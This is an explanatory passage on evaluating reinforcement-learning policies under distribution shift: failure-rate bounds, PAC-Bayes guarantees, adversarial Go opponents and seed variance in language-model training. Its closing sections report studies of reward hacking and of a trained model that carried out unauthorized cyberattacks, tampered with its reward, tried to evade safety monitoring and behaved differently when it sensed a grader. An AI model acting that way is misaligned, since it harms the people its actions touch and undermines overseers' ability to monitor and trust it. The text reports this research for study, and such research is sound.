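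The bound covers one policy with fixed weights, under the distribution that supplied the test episodes. GS and colleagues show that the failure rate can be much higher under a different distribution. They trained one policy per algorithm and task, then ran each for 10,000 episodes in every test condition. They accepted a policy if the upper bound on its failure probability was at most 5%. The bounds for all the noise settings in a test held jointly with 90% confidence. One policy, which steers a simple robot to a series of goals, passed with a failure rate of 2.9% and an upper bound of 3.3%. When they added noise to its actions, the rate stayed at about 3%. When they added noise to both its actions and its observations, the rate was 68%. The original bound was correct and precise, but it did not apply when the robot's observations were noisy.

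### Assuming a limit on the shift

We can extend a bound on the failure rate from the old distribution to a new one if we assume a limit on how far apart the two distributions are. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If 5% of floors used to be wet and 10% are wet now, and nothing else has changed, the distance is 0.05.

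Let *f*(*c*) be the policy's failure probability in context *c*. The shift changes the overall failure probability by

Σ<sub>c</sub> *f*(*c*) [ p_test(*c*) − p_train(*c*) ].

Since *f*(*c*) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest if the policy always fails in the contexts that have become more common and never fails in the others. In that case it equals the total variation distance. Therefore

Pr<sub>test</sub>(failure) ≤ Pr<sub>train</sub>(failure) + TV(p_train, p_test).

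After 128 clean episodes and a shift with a distance of 0.05, the bound is 2.3% + 5%, or about 7.3%. The added 5% in effect counts every extra wet floor as a fall.

The bound can cover contexts that training never included, as long as they are rare. If friction was evenly spread from 0.4 to 2.0 in training and is now evenly spread from 0.35 to 2.0, about 3% of floors are new and the distance is 0.03. But if every floor now has friction of 0.35, the distance is 1 and the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 100%.

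The bound is also useless for showing that failures are very rare, because it can never be lower than the distance. With a distance of 0.05, we couldn't use the bound to show that the failure probability after the shift is below 5%, even with a million failure-free episodes from before the shift. To support a claimed failure probability of 1 in 10,000, the distance would have to be smaller than 1 in 10,000, which means almost no shift.

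A different assumption sometimes gives a tighter bound. If no context becomes more than M times as common as before, the failure probability can be at most M times what it was. Wet floors became twice as common in the example, so this bound is 4.6% instead of 7.3%, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 would only weaken to 1 in 5,000. The assumption fails if the shift introduces a context that never occurred before.

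### Where could the distance come from?

The easiest case is a shift that someone has chosen or can count. A company that moves its robots from one warehouse to another can survey the floors in both. But a survey covers only the categories it records. If some dry floors in the new warehouse have oil on them, a comparison of wet and dry floors will not show it. Adding more detail to the categories can increase the measured distance between the two warehouses but never reduce it, so a coarse survey may understate the shift.

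Changes in the dynamics are harder to handle because there may be no unchanged contexts to count, as when a motor weakens in every episode. The comparison then has to cover whole trajectories, the sequences of states that the robot passes through. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) compares trajectories for an agent that imitates an expert and stops when it reaches unfamiliar situations. Even if the distributions of the next state differ by only 0.001 at each step, the distance between the distributions of 1,000-step trajectories can be as large as 0.63.

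The distance also depends on which policy is acting. *Learning When to Stop* measures it on the expert's trajectories, and its bound needs an extra term because the deployed policy may reach states the expert would not. Data on human drivers in a new city would have the same limitation for testing a driving policy, which may get into situations the human drivers would not.

When nobody can measure the new conditions, the distance to them is only an assumption. The diabetes shield had a similar problem. Its theorem was sound but depended on an error margin that the tests on new patients did not support. A report that states the assumed distance can still be useful, because readers can judge whether it is plausible.

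### Guarantees for unseen environments

The zero-failure bound requires fresh test episodes. PAC-Bayes, a branch of learning theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), instead derives a guarantee from the training environments. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) applied it in *PAC-Bayes Control* to robots that must handle new obstacle courses or objects.

The method works as follows:

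1. Before looking at the training environments, choose a probability distribution P₀ over policies, called the prior.
2. Draw N training environments independently from the distribution of interest, and simulate the policies in them.
3. Use the results to choose a new distribution P, which gives more weight to policies that did well.
4. For each use, draw a policy at random from P.

If costs lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training environments,

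expected cost in new environments ≤ average training cost + √{ [ KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ) ] / (2N) }.

KL(P‖P₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far P has moved from the prior. The square root term penalizes possible overfitting. It grows if the training results strongly influence P, and shrinks as the number of environments increases. The guarantee holds for every P at once, so it remains valid when the designer searches for the P with the lowest bound.

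Majumdar and colleagues tested this on a simulated vehicle that uses a distance sensor to steer among 20 to 40 cylinders. They chose among 50 simple steering rules and assigned each collision a cost of 1, so the expected cost is the collision probability. The guarantees hold with 99% confidence, and the last column comes from 100,000 new obstacle courses.

| Training environments | Guaranteed collision rate, at most | Estimated actual rate |
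|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

The guaranteed limit on the failure rate is about twice the actual rate with 100 environments, but fairly close to it with 10,000. These figures are useful for comparing designs, but failures at these rates are far from what most people would call rare. The guarantee also covers only the average over policies drawn from P, so a single policy that the owner draws and keeps may do worse.

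The researchers also flew a small drone through real obstacle courses. Using 1,000 simulated courses, they had guaranteed a success rate of at least 88.6%, and the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 real flights. That is consistent with the guarantee but does little to confirm it, since 20 flights with two failures show only that the failure rate is probably below about 28%. The guarantee applies to simulated courses, and it extends to real flights only if the simulator is accurate enough.

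### A guarantee that allows for a shift

Majumdar and colleagues extended the method to test environments from a different distribution, provided its KL divergence from the training distribution stays below a stated limit. In their experiment, all the cylinders in a course had the same radius. Training favoured small radii, while the test spread them evenly between 0.1 and 1.1 metres, which made the average radius 11 centimetres larger. The divergence between the two distributions was 0.0819. These are the results with 5,000 training environments:

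| Guarantee | Collision rate, at most | Estimated actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on smaller obstacles, valid for the same distribution | 7.0% | 5.4% |
| Trained on smaller obstacles, valid for any distribution within 0.0819 | 19.7% | 8.2% on larger obstacles |
| Trained on larger obstacles, valid for the same distribution | 11.0% | 7.9% |

The guarantee held after the shift by a wide margin. Part of that margin is unavoidable, because the guarantee has to cover every distribution within the limit, including those concentrated on the courses where the vehicle does worst.

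In the last row, training directly on larger obstacles with the same number of environments lowered the guaranteed upper bound on the collision rate from 19.7% to 11.0%, although the actual rates were almost the same. If a team can sample the new conditions, doing so is better than assuming a limit on how different they are.

The researchers could calculate the divergence only because they had designed both distributions, but a robot's owner usually knows neither. A divergence can also be hard to interpret. Pinsker's inequality, which *PACT* (2026) uses to limit how much a robot policy changes during training, converts it to a total variation distance of at most √(KL/2). A divergence of 0.0819 means a distance of at most 0.20. Adding that to the 7.0% in the first row would give a bound of about 27%, so using the divergence directly is clearly better here.

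The method still cannot show that very rare failures stay rare. With the same limit of 0.0819, its formula would let a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 rise to about 1.9%, nearly 200 times the original. The size of the divergence alone cannot rule out such an increase, though slightly larger obstacles would not necessarily cause one.

KL divergence also can't show how far apart two distributions are when they don't overlap. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (Ren and Majumdar, 2021) illustrates this with objects of different lengths. Suppose three sets of objects have lengths of 0 to 1 metre, 1 to 2 metres and 2 to 3 metres. The ranges don't overlap, so for every pair of sets the KL divergence is infinite and the total variation distance is 1. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the probability has to move on average to turn one distribution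 into another, so it is 1 metre between neighbouring sets and 2 metres between the shortest and the longest.

The Wasserstein distance can therefore describe a move to entirely new values, such as friction of 0.35. Using it to bound the failure probability also requires assuming that a small change in the context causes only a small change in that probability. Data from the old floors cannot confirm this assumption, as the example of two worlds with identical floors above 0.4 showed.

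Ren and Majumdar use the distance mainly to train better policies. Their objective minimizes a worst case, as the robust MDP objective does, but over distributions of environments instead of transition rules. Their system learns to generate realistic objects that are harder for its current policy to grasp, and adds them to the training set. They tested three policies per method on a real robot arm with 40 household objects. Policies trained with their method grasped 95% to 97.5% of the objects, compared with 90% for domain randomization and 82.5% to 85% for training without extra objects. These results are stronger evidence than their formal bound, which covers the cost that a neural network predicts instead of the actual cost.

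### Searching for rare failures

Most random test episodes are easy and reveal little. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained policies to keep a simulated humanoid standing. A typical policy trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes and then fell about once in 110,000. A tester would need more random episodes than the policy had trained on to have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall.

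Their solution uses the fact that policies fail more often early in training. They recorded which starting conditions caused those failures and trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition. To find a failure in the finished policy, the search draws thousands of starting conditions, runs the policy from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeats. For the humanoid, this took a median of 33 episodes. For the car, it took five, compared with about 1,000 random episodes.

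Choosing dangerous starts on purpose makes failures look far too common, but a method called importance sampling can correct for this. Suppose a certain pose makes up 0.1% of normal starts and 10% of test starts. Each fall from that pose then counts as one hundredth of a fall. In general, if *p*(*x*) is the normal probability of starting condition *x* and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the test, the estimated failure probability is

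(1/*n*) Σ<sub>t</sub> [ *p*(*x*<sub>t</sub>) / *q*(*x*<sub>t</sub>) ] *C*<sub>t</sub>,

where *C*<sub>t</sub> is 1 if episode *t* ended in failure and 0 otherwise. The average of this estimate over many repeated tests is correct even if the predictor is poor, provided the test never completely excludes a condition that can cause failure.

For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes with their guided method to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, while random testing needed 510,000. They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy. In the random tests, 36 versions never failed, so a tester would have had no reason to prefer one of these to another. The guided method picked a version at least three times as reliable as the one random testing would have chosen on average.

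A poor predictor can still be dangerous in practice. If it gives a low score to a condition that causes failures, the test will rarely include that condition, and with a limited number of episodes it will usually underestimate the failure rate. This is most likely when the finished policy fails in ways that weaker policies did not, because the predictor learns from those weaker policies. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is insufficient in that case.

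Their search also stays within the distribution of starting conditions used in training, so it does not test a shift. If a team can describe and run the new conditions, it can replace *p* with p_test in the formula and estimate the failure rate after the shift. The predictor may be less reliable under the new conditions because its examples come from the old ones.

### Strong Go programs and unusual opponents

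In a game, the opponent is part of the environment, so a new opponent can be a severe distribution shift. KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human, learned by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Training them took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and they won more than 97% of games against it at a superhuman setting.

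The programs that beat KataGo lose even to amateurs. They steer the game into unusual positions in which KataGo makes serious mistakes. The same approach works against other strong Go programs, and human experts can learn it. KataGo lost less often when it searched further ahead, but it still lost 72% of games when it examined 10 million positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first, which KataGo's developer had already applied, was to add examples of the problem positions to the program's training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. For the third, they trained a program with a different kind of neural network.

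| Defence | Games lost to opponents that already existed | Games lost to a newly trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Training on problem positions | None against the original opponent | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few percent against opponents from earlier rounds | 81%, or 42% against a different opponent with much deeper search |
| A different kind of network | 2.5% against the original opponent | 78% |

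Every defence does well in the middle column and fails in the last one. Tseng and colleagues conclude that it is easy to defend against any fixed opponent, but that none of the defences holds up against an opponent trained specifically to beat it. A defender may learn to beat particular opponents without learning to handle the underlying weakness, just as a policy may learn its training levels without learning to handle new ones. Most of the new opponents were variations on the original one, and humans found all of them about equally easy to handle.

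The defences increased the computing power needed for an attack. One new opponent won 81% of games after nine rounds of defence, but only 4% when the defender searched eight times as many positions. Making attacks need more computing power may be enough protection in some applications, though the new opponents still used much less of it than the defenders.

Similar results have appeared in smaller games. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that some card-game agents were closely matched against each other, but their results differed by 28 percentage points against an opponent trained to exploit them. The size of that difference is uncertain because there was only one training run per defending agent. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) compares an adversary that blocks an agent's most important moves with one that blocks moves at random. In a family of simplified poker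 games, the targeted adversary did 2.2 times as much damage as the random one in the smallest game and 4.8 times as much in the largest. If that pattern holds more widely, random disturbances become a worse guide to deliberate ones as tasks get more complex.

Defences can also reduce a policy's performance. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested 192 combinations of attacks on an agent's observations and defences against them, in a landing task and a driving task. Some common defences reduced performance more than the attacks did. A defended policy therefore also needs testing under ordinary conditions.

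### Random tests or deliberate search?

Uesato and colleagues argue that random testing creates a false sense of safety, while GS and colleagues base their whole procedure on it. If GS and colleagues had tested the humanoid with 10,000 random episodes, they would have had about a 9% chance of seeing a fall. If they saw none, the zero-failure bound would have been 3 in 10,000, which is true of a policy that falls once in 110,000 episodes. The test would mislead only someone who took the absence of failures to mean that the policy cannot fail. A bound of 3 in 10,000 may be good enough when a failure means that a robot drops a parcel, but not when it means that a car hits a pedestrian.

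Search has the opposite limitation, because it can find failures without measuring how often they occur. An adversary's 97% win rate against KataGo does not show how often KataGo loses to ordinary players, who would almost never play as the adversary does. Importance sampling can turn search results into a frequency if there is a known distribution to correct towards, such as the humanoid's starting poses, but there is no such distribution for an opponent who is free to choose. Frequency is usually the right measure for changes in the floor under a robot, because the floor is not chosen to exploit the robot's weak points. The worst case matters more for a system that people have a reason to attack, because a weakness can go from almost never occurring to occurring in every game once someone finds it.

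A search that finds no failures is weak evidence that a policy is safe. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, three of the defenders seemed fairly robust because the attackers trained against them did poorly. The attacker from the final round then beat every defender. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck during training. A random test with no failures at least gives a statistical upper bound on the failure rate in the conditions tested, whereas a failed search shows only that one method found nothing in the amount of searching it did.

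The two kinds of test work well together if the search comes first. A team can look for failures, retrain the policy to remove them, and then run random episodes under the conditions it expects the policy to face in use. Retraining produces a different policy, so if the team runs 30,000 clean episodes and then fixes a failure found by a search, it has to start the count again from zero.

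## Does the same problem arise when language models are trained with reinforcement learning?

Large language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train them to predict huge amounts of existing text, and many then use reinforcement learning to improve their maths, coding or use of tools. A program or another model grades each answer, and the grade is the reward. The terms used for robots carry over:

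| Term | For a walking robot | For a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The trained controller | The trained model |
| Context | A stretch of ground | A prompt or task |
| Episode seed | The starting pose and other chance events | The random choice of each token in an answer |
| Training seed | Initial weights and exploration | The order of the training prompts, the answers sampled in training, and the initial values of any added weights |

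Repeated runs of the reinforcement learning stage usually start from the same pretrained model, so a new training seed changes less than it does for a policy trained from scratch. But this stage can still take too much compute to repeat. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) relies on a single model for most of its results, because testing a model on many episodes takes less compute than training another one.

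### Scores that move without any retraining

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine released models 20 times each on the maths problem sets AIME'24 (30 problems), AMC'23 (40) and MATH500 (500), changing only the seed that controls sampling. A model's score varied by up to 15 percentage points on AIME'24, where each correct answer adds 3.3 points, and by up to 13 on AMC'23. The paper's text describes the 15 points as a standard deviation, but the standard deviation cannot exceed about 9 points with 30 independently sampled answers, and those in the main results are mostly 3 to 7. Moving a model to a different computer cluster changed its AIME'24 score by up to 8 points.

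Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten test runs on sets this small. They then retested published models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning. These are some of the gains over the model each group started from, in percentage points:

| Model | Starting model | Gain on AIME'24 | Gain on AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill 1.5B | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| FastCuRL | R1-Distill 1.5B | 7.6 | 4.7 |
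| Open-RS1 | R1-Distill 1.5B | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 7.3 | 0.1 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests, but the retest found no significant improvement. Among the models built on R1-Distill 1.5B, only DeepScaleR improved reliably across the benchmarks. Reinforcement learning did help the Qwen2.5 Math models on larger tests. Oat-Zero, for example, raised the MATH500 score from 64.3% to 79.4%.

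AIME'25 is a later edition of the same exam, so it resembles a set of held-out levels. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret the gains that disappear on AIME'25 as overfitting. Developers may have caused this by choosing their data and settings while watching AIME'24 scores.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from sampling the answers, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeating the 30-problem AIME'24 test ten times reduces only the prediction noise. Neither kind includes variation between training runs, and each released model came from a particular run. The retest is therefore good evidence that the released DeepScaleR model beats its starting model, but it cannot show that the same training recipe would succeed again.

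### Repeated training runs in 2026

Several papers from 2026 repeated the training with different seeds, and some of their results changed. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same prompt, with a modified version called Cue-GRPO. In the main experiment, Cue-GRPO solved 8.6% of AIME problems on a single attempt and GRPO solved 7.6%. With two other training seeds, Cue-GRPO trailed GRPO by 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points. But with 256 attempts per problem, Cue-GRPO led by 2.3 to 4.4 points across all three seeds.

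*Outcome-Routed Distillation and Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also reports that a second training seed reproduced some results but not others. The gain of about 18 points in using software tools appeared again. In maths, the first run showed no significant loss at one setting, but the second showed a significant loss of 4 points.

Other experiments are much more stable. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trains models to write code, the standard deviation across three runs was at most 0.5 points for a model with 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 for one with 7 billion. In *DAGent* (2026), a study of research agents, it stayed below 1.6 points, and no seed reversed the ranking of the two algorithms. At the other extreme, Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, measured about 5 points. (This is the book cited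 earlier by its subtitle, *What Broke & Why*.)

These differences strongly affect how many runs an experiment needs. By the usual formula, detecting a gain of 2 points takes one or two runs per method if the standard deviation is 0.5 and ten if it is 1.6, far fewer than Verma's 99. The problem therefore persists, but its size depends on the model, the task and the measure. A small test can also add to the measured spread. *SD-Search* (2026) trained with five seeds and found standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.0 points on tests with thousands of questions, but 2.2 to 2.8 on a test with 125.

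### Why more prompts do not replace more runs

A developer who cannot afford a second training run can still test one model on thousands of prompts. Using more prompts shrinks every term in the variance formula for runs and contexts except the one for differences between runs.

Suppose two training methods are equally good. Each produces models that solve 70% of problems on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. A researcher trains one model with each method, tests each model on its own random sample of 1,000 problems, and applies a significance test that accounts only for variation from the choice of problems. The difference will be significant about 25% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With 10,000 problems per model, this rises to about 66%, because a larger sample makes it easier to detect the real difference between the two models, which the researcher then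 wrongly attributes to the methods.

The same problem appears in *Why2Speak* (2026), which measures how much a model's behaviour depends on its written reasoning. Three training runs that rewarded accuracy gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each was statistically significant when compared with controls from the same run, yet the second has the opposite sign. Anyone who had trained only one of these models could have reported a clear finding about the reward, and testing on more prompts would have made it look clearer.

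In a small pilot, Afrin and Shihab's *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) compared two ways of choosing training prompts, using three pairs of training runs and 120 test prompts. The models were trained with DPO, which learns directly from preferences between answers, without a separate reward model. The pilot correctly treated the prompts as repeated measurements of each model, which left one difference per pair of runs: 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The 95% interval for the average difference runs from −0.023 to 0.069. The paper's exact test calculates how often random plus and minus signs would give an average at least this far from zero. Three differences have only eight possible sign patterns, so the two-sided p-value cannot be lower than 0.25, however many prompts each model answers. Getting it below 0.05 would take at least six pairs of runs.

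A few runs can be enough to detect a large effect. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by cheating, for example by making a program exit before its tests run. Models that learn to do this sometimes start to misbehave in unrelated ways. Jose and Stastny tested whether they could prevent this wider misbehaviour by first training a model on documents that present reward hacking as acceptable, but the documents made it worse. On a scale where higher scores mean more misaligned behaviour, four runs with the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55, and five runs without them scored 0.25 to 0.36. A test on the nine run averages gave p = 0.008, the lowest value possible with four and five runs. The error bars in their main chart pool test samples from all runs, which they acknowledge can understate the variation, so an appendix repeats the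 analysis with one score per run.

### When is one run enough?

Verma argues that one seed is sometimes enough, if measurements within the trial show that the result must be stable. Verma tested speculative decoding, in which a small, fast program drafts several tokens and the main model checks them, and measured how many drafted tokens the main model accepted. The standard deviation between prompts was only 0.082, and the result varied by 1.6 percentage points across levels of sampling randomness. Verma therefore reported the result with a margin of 2 points either way, without running a second seed.

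This is reasonable for a system that already exists, because the claim is about that system and many prompts sample its behaviour. It doesn't work for a claim about training, since stable behaviour within one run doesn't limit how the next run will turn out. Verma accepts this in a table that rules out single-seed claims about a 2-point accuracy gain from reinforcement learning or about a method's stability across runs. Verma also withdrew an earlier single-seed claim that storing a model's weights in a compressed 4-bit format did not reduce its quality.

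Another approach is to repeat one experiment and assume that the others vary by a similar amount. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) trains three times in its main setting, finds a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, and uses single runs elsewhere. This is better than no repetition, but the amount of variation can differ between settings, even within one experiment. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), the rate of valid answers had a standard deviation of 0.3 points across six models trained with a correct answer key, and 2.6 points across six trained with a key written by a language model.

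Results can be stable across training runs on one measure but vary on another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model with the same recipe. All three resulting models always reasoned in Greek, as intended, but two scored about 76 for accuracy and the third scored 68.7.

If the standard deviation between runs is known to be σ for both methods, and scores are roughly normally distributed, one run of each can reveal a difference larger than about 2.8σ. This threshold is 1.1 points if σ is 0.4 and 14 points if σ is 5. The 18-point gain in tool use would exceed both, but most gains that papers report from small changes to an algorithm would be below 14 points.

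### Aligned in ordinary tests, misaligned in agentic ones

One run is also enough to show that something can happen. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were vulnerable to reward hacking. They wanted to see what a real training run might produce if developers did little to prevent cheating.

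The model appeared aligned in evaluations that had no clear grader, or no harmful option that would earn a high reward. In simulated agentic tasks, where a model uses tools over many steps, it carried out unauthorized cyberattacks to get a better score, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. The version from before this training never carried out unauthorized attacks in the simulations, so the training is a likely cause. The researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or sabotage of research.

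A larger number of ordinary prompts would have given a more precise estimate of the model's good behaviour but still missed the problem. Like the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin, the model remained competent while pursuing the wrong goal. The agentic tasks were also closer to the reinforcement learning environments in that they offered a score the model could raise by cheating. A test can therefore be very different from the training tasks and still be easy to pass.

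This experiment does not show how often such training produces a model like this one. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone but showed almost no wider misalignment. Alignment gains can also depend on the test. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* studied an extra stage of training on documents about alignment. According to Jose and Stastny, alignment scores rose in tests that resembled the documents, but the gains disappeared in more realistic tests or after further training.

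Language models can also respond to signs of a test, which a robot walking on a slippery floor has no reason to do. OpenAI calls models "reward-seeking" if they adjust their behaviour to what they expect a grader to reward. It reports that versions of several leading models reason explicitly about the grader during training, without special prompting. For such a model, moving from a test to ordinary use may itself be a distribution shift, because the apparent presence of a grader is part of the context. Anthropic says it is still difficult to reliably find the most concerning behaviour before release.

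### When the training distribution is unknown

Anyone can check whether a friction of 0.35 falls within the walking robot's declared training range. Outsiders can rarely make a similar check for a language model, because developers often do not disclose the text or the reinforcement learning tasks they used. Each stage of training also has its own distribution, so a problem that is new to the reinforcement learning stage may have appeared word for word in the pretraining text.

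A developer can at least check its own data. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that training on realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains that the training did not use. They work at OpenAI and know which domains those were, but readers without the data have to trust their account. That account covers only the reinforcement learning stage, and earlier training may have included the other domains.

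Problems written after training ended cannot have been in the training data, so a model cannot score well on them simply by recalling the answers. They may still be similar to problems in the training data, as a new edition of a maths exam is similar to earlier ones. An evaluator who does not know the training distribution can instead run two tests that differ in one controlled way, such as whether the model has tools or is shown how a grader will score the task, and report how often it misbehaves in each. Any difference between the two rates is evidence of the effect of that change, whether or not either test is out-of-distribution.
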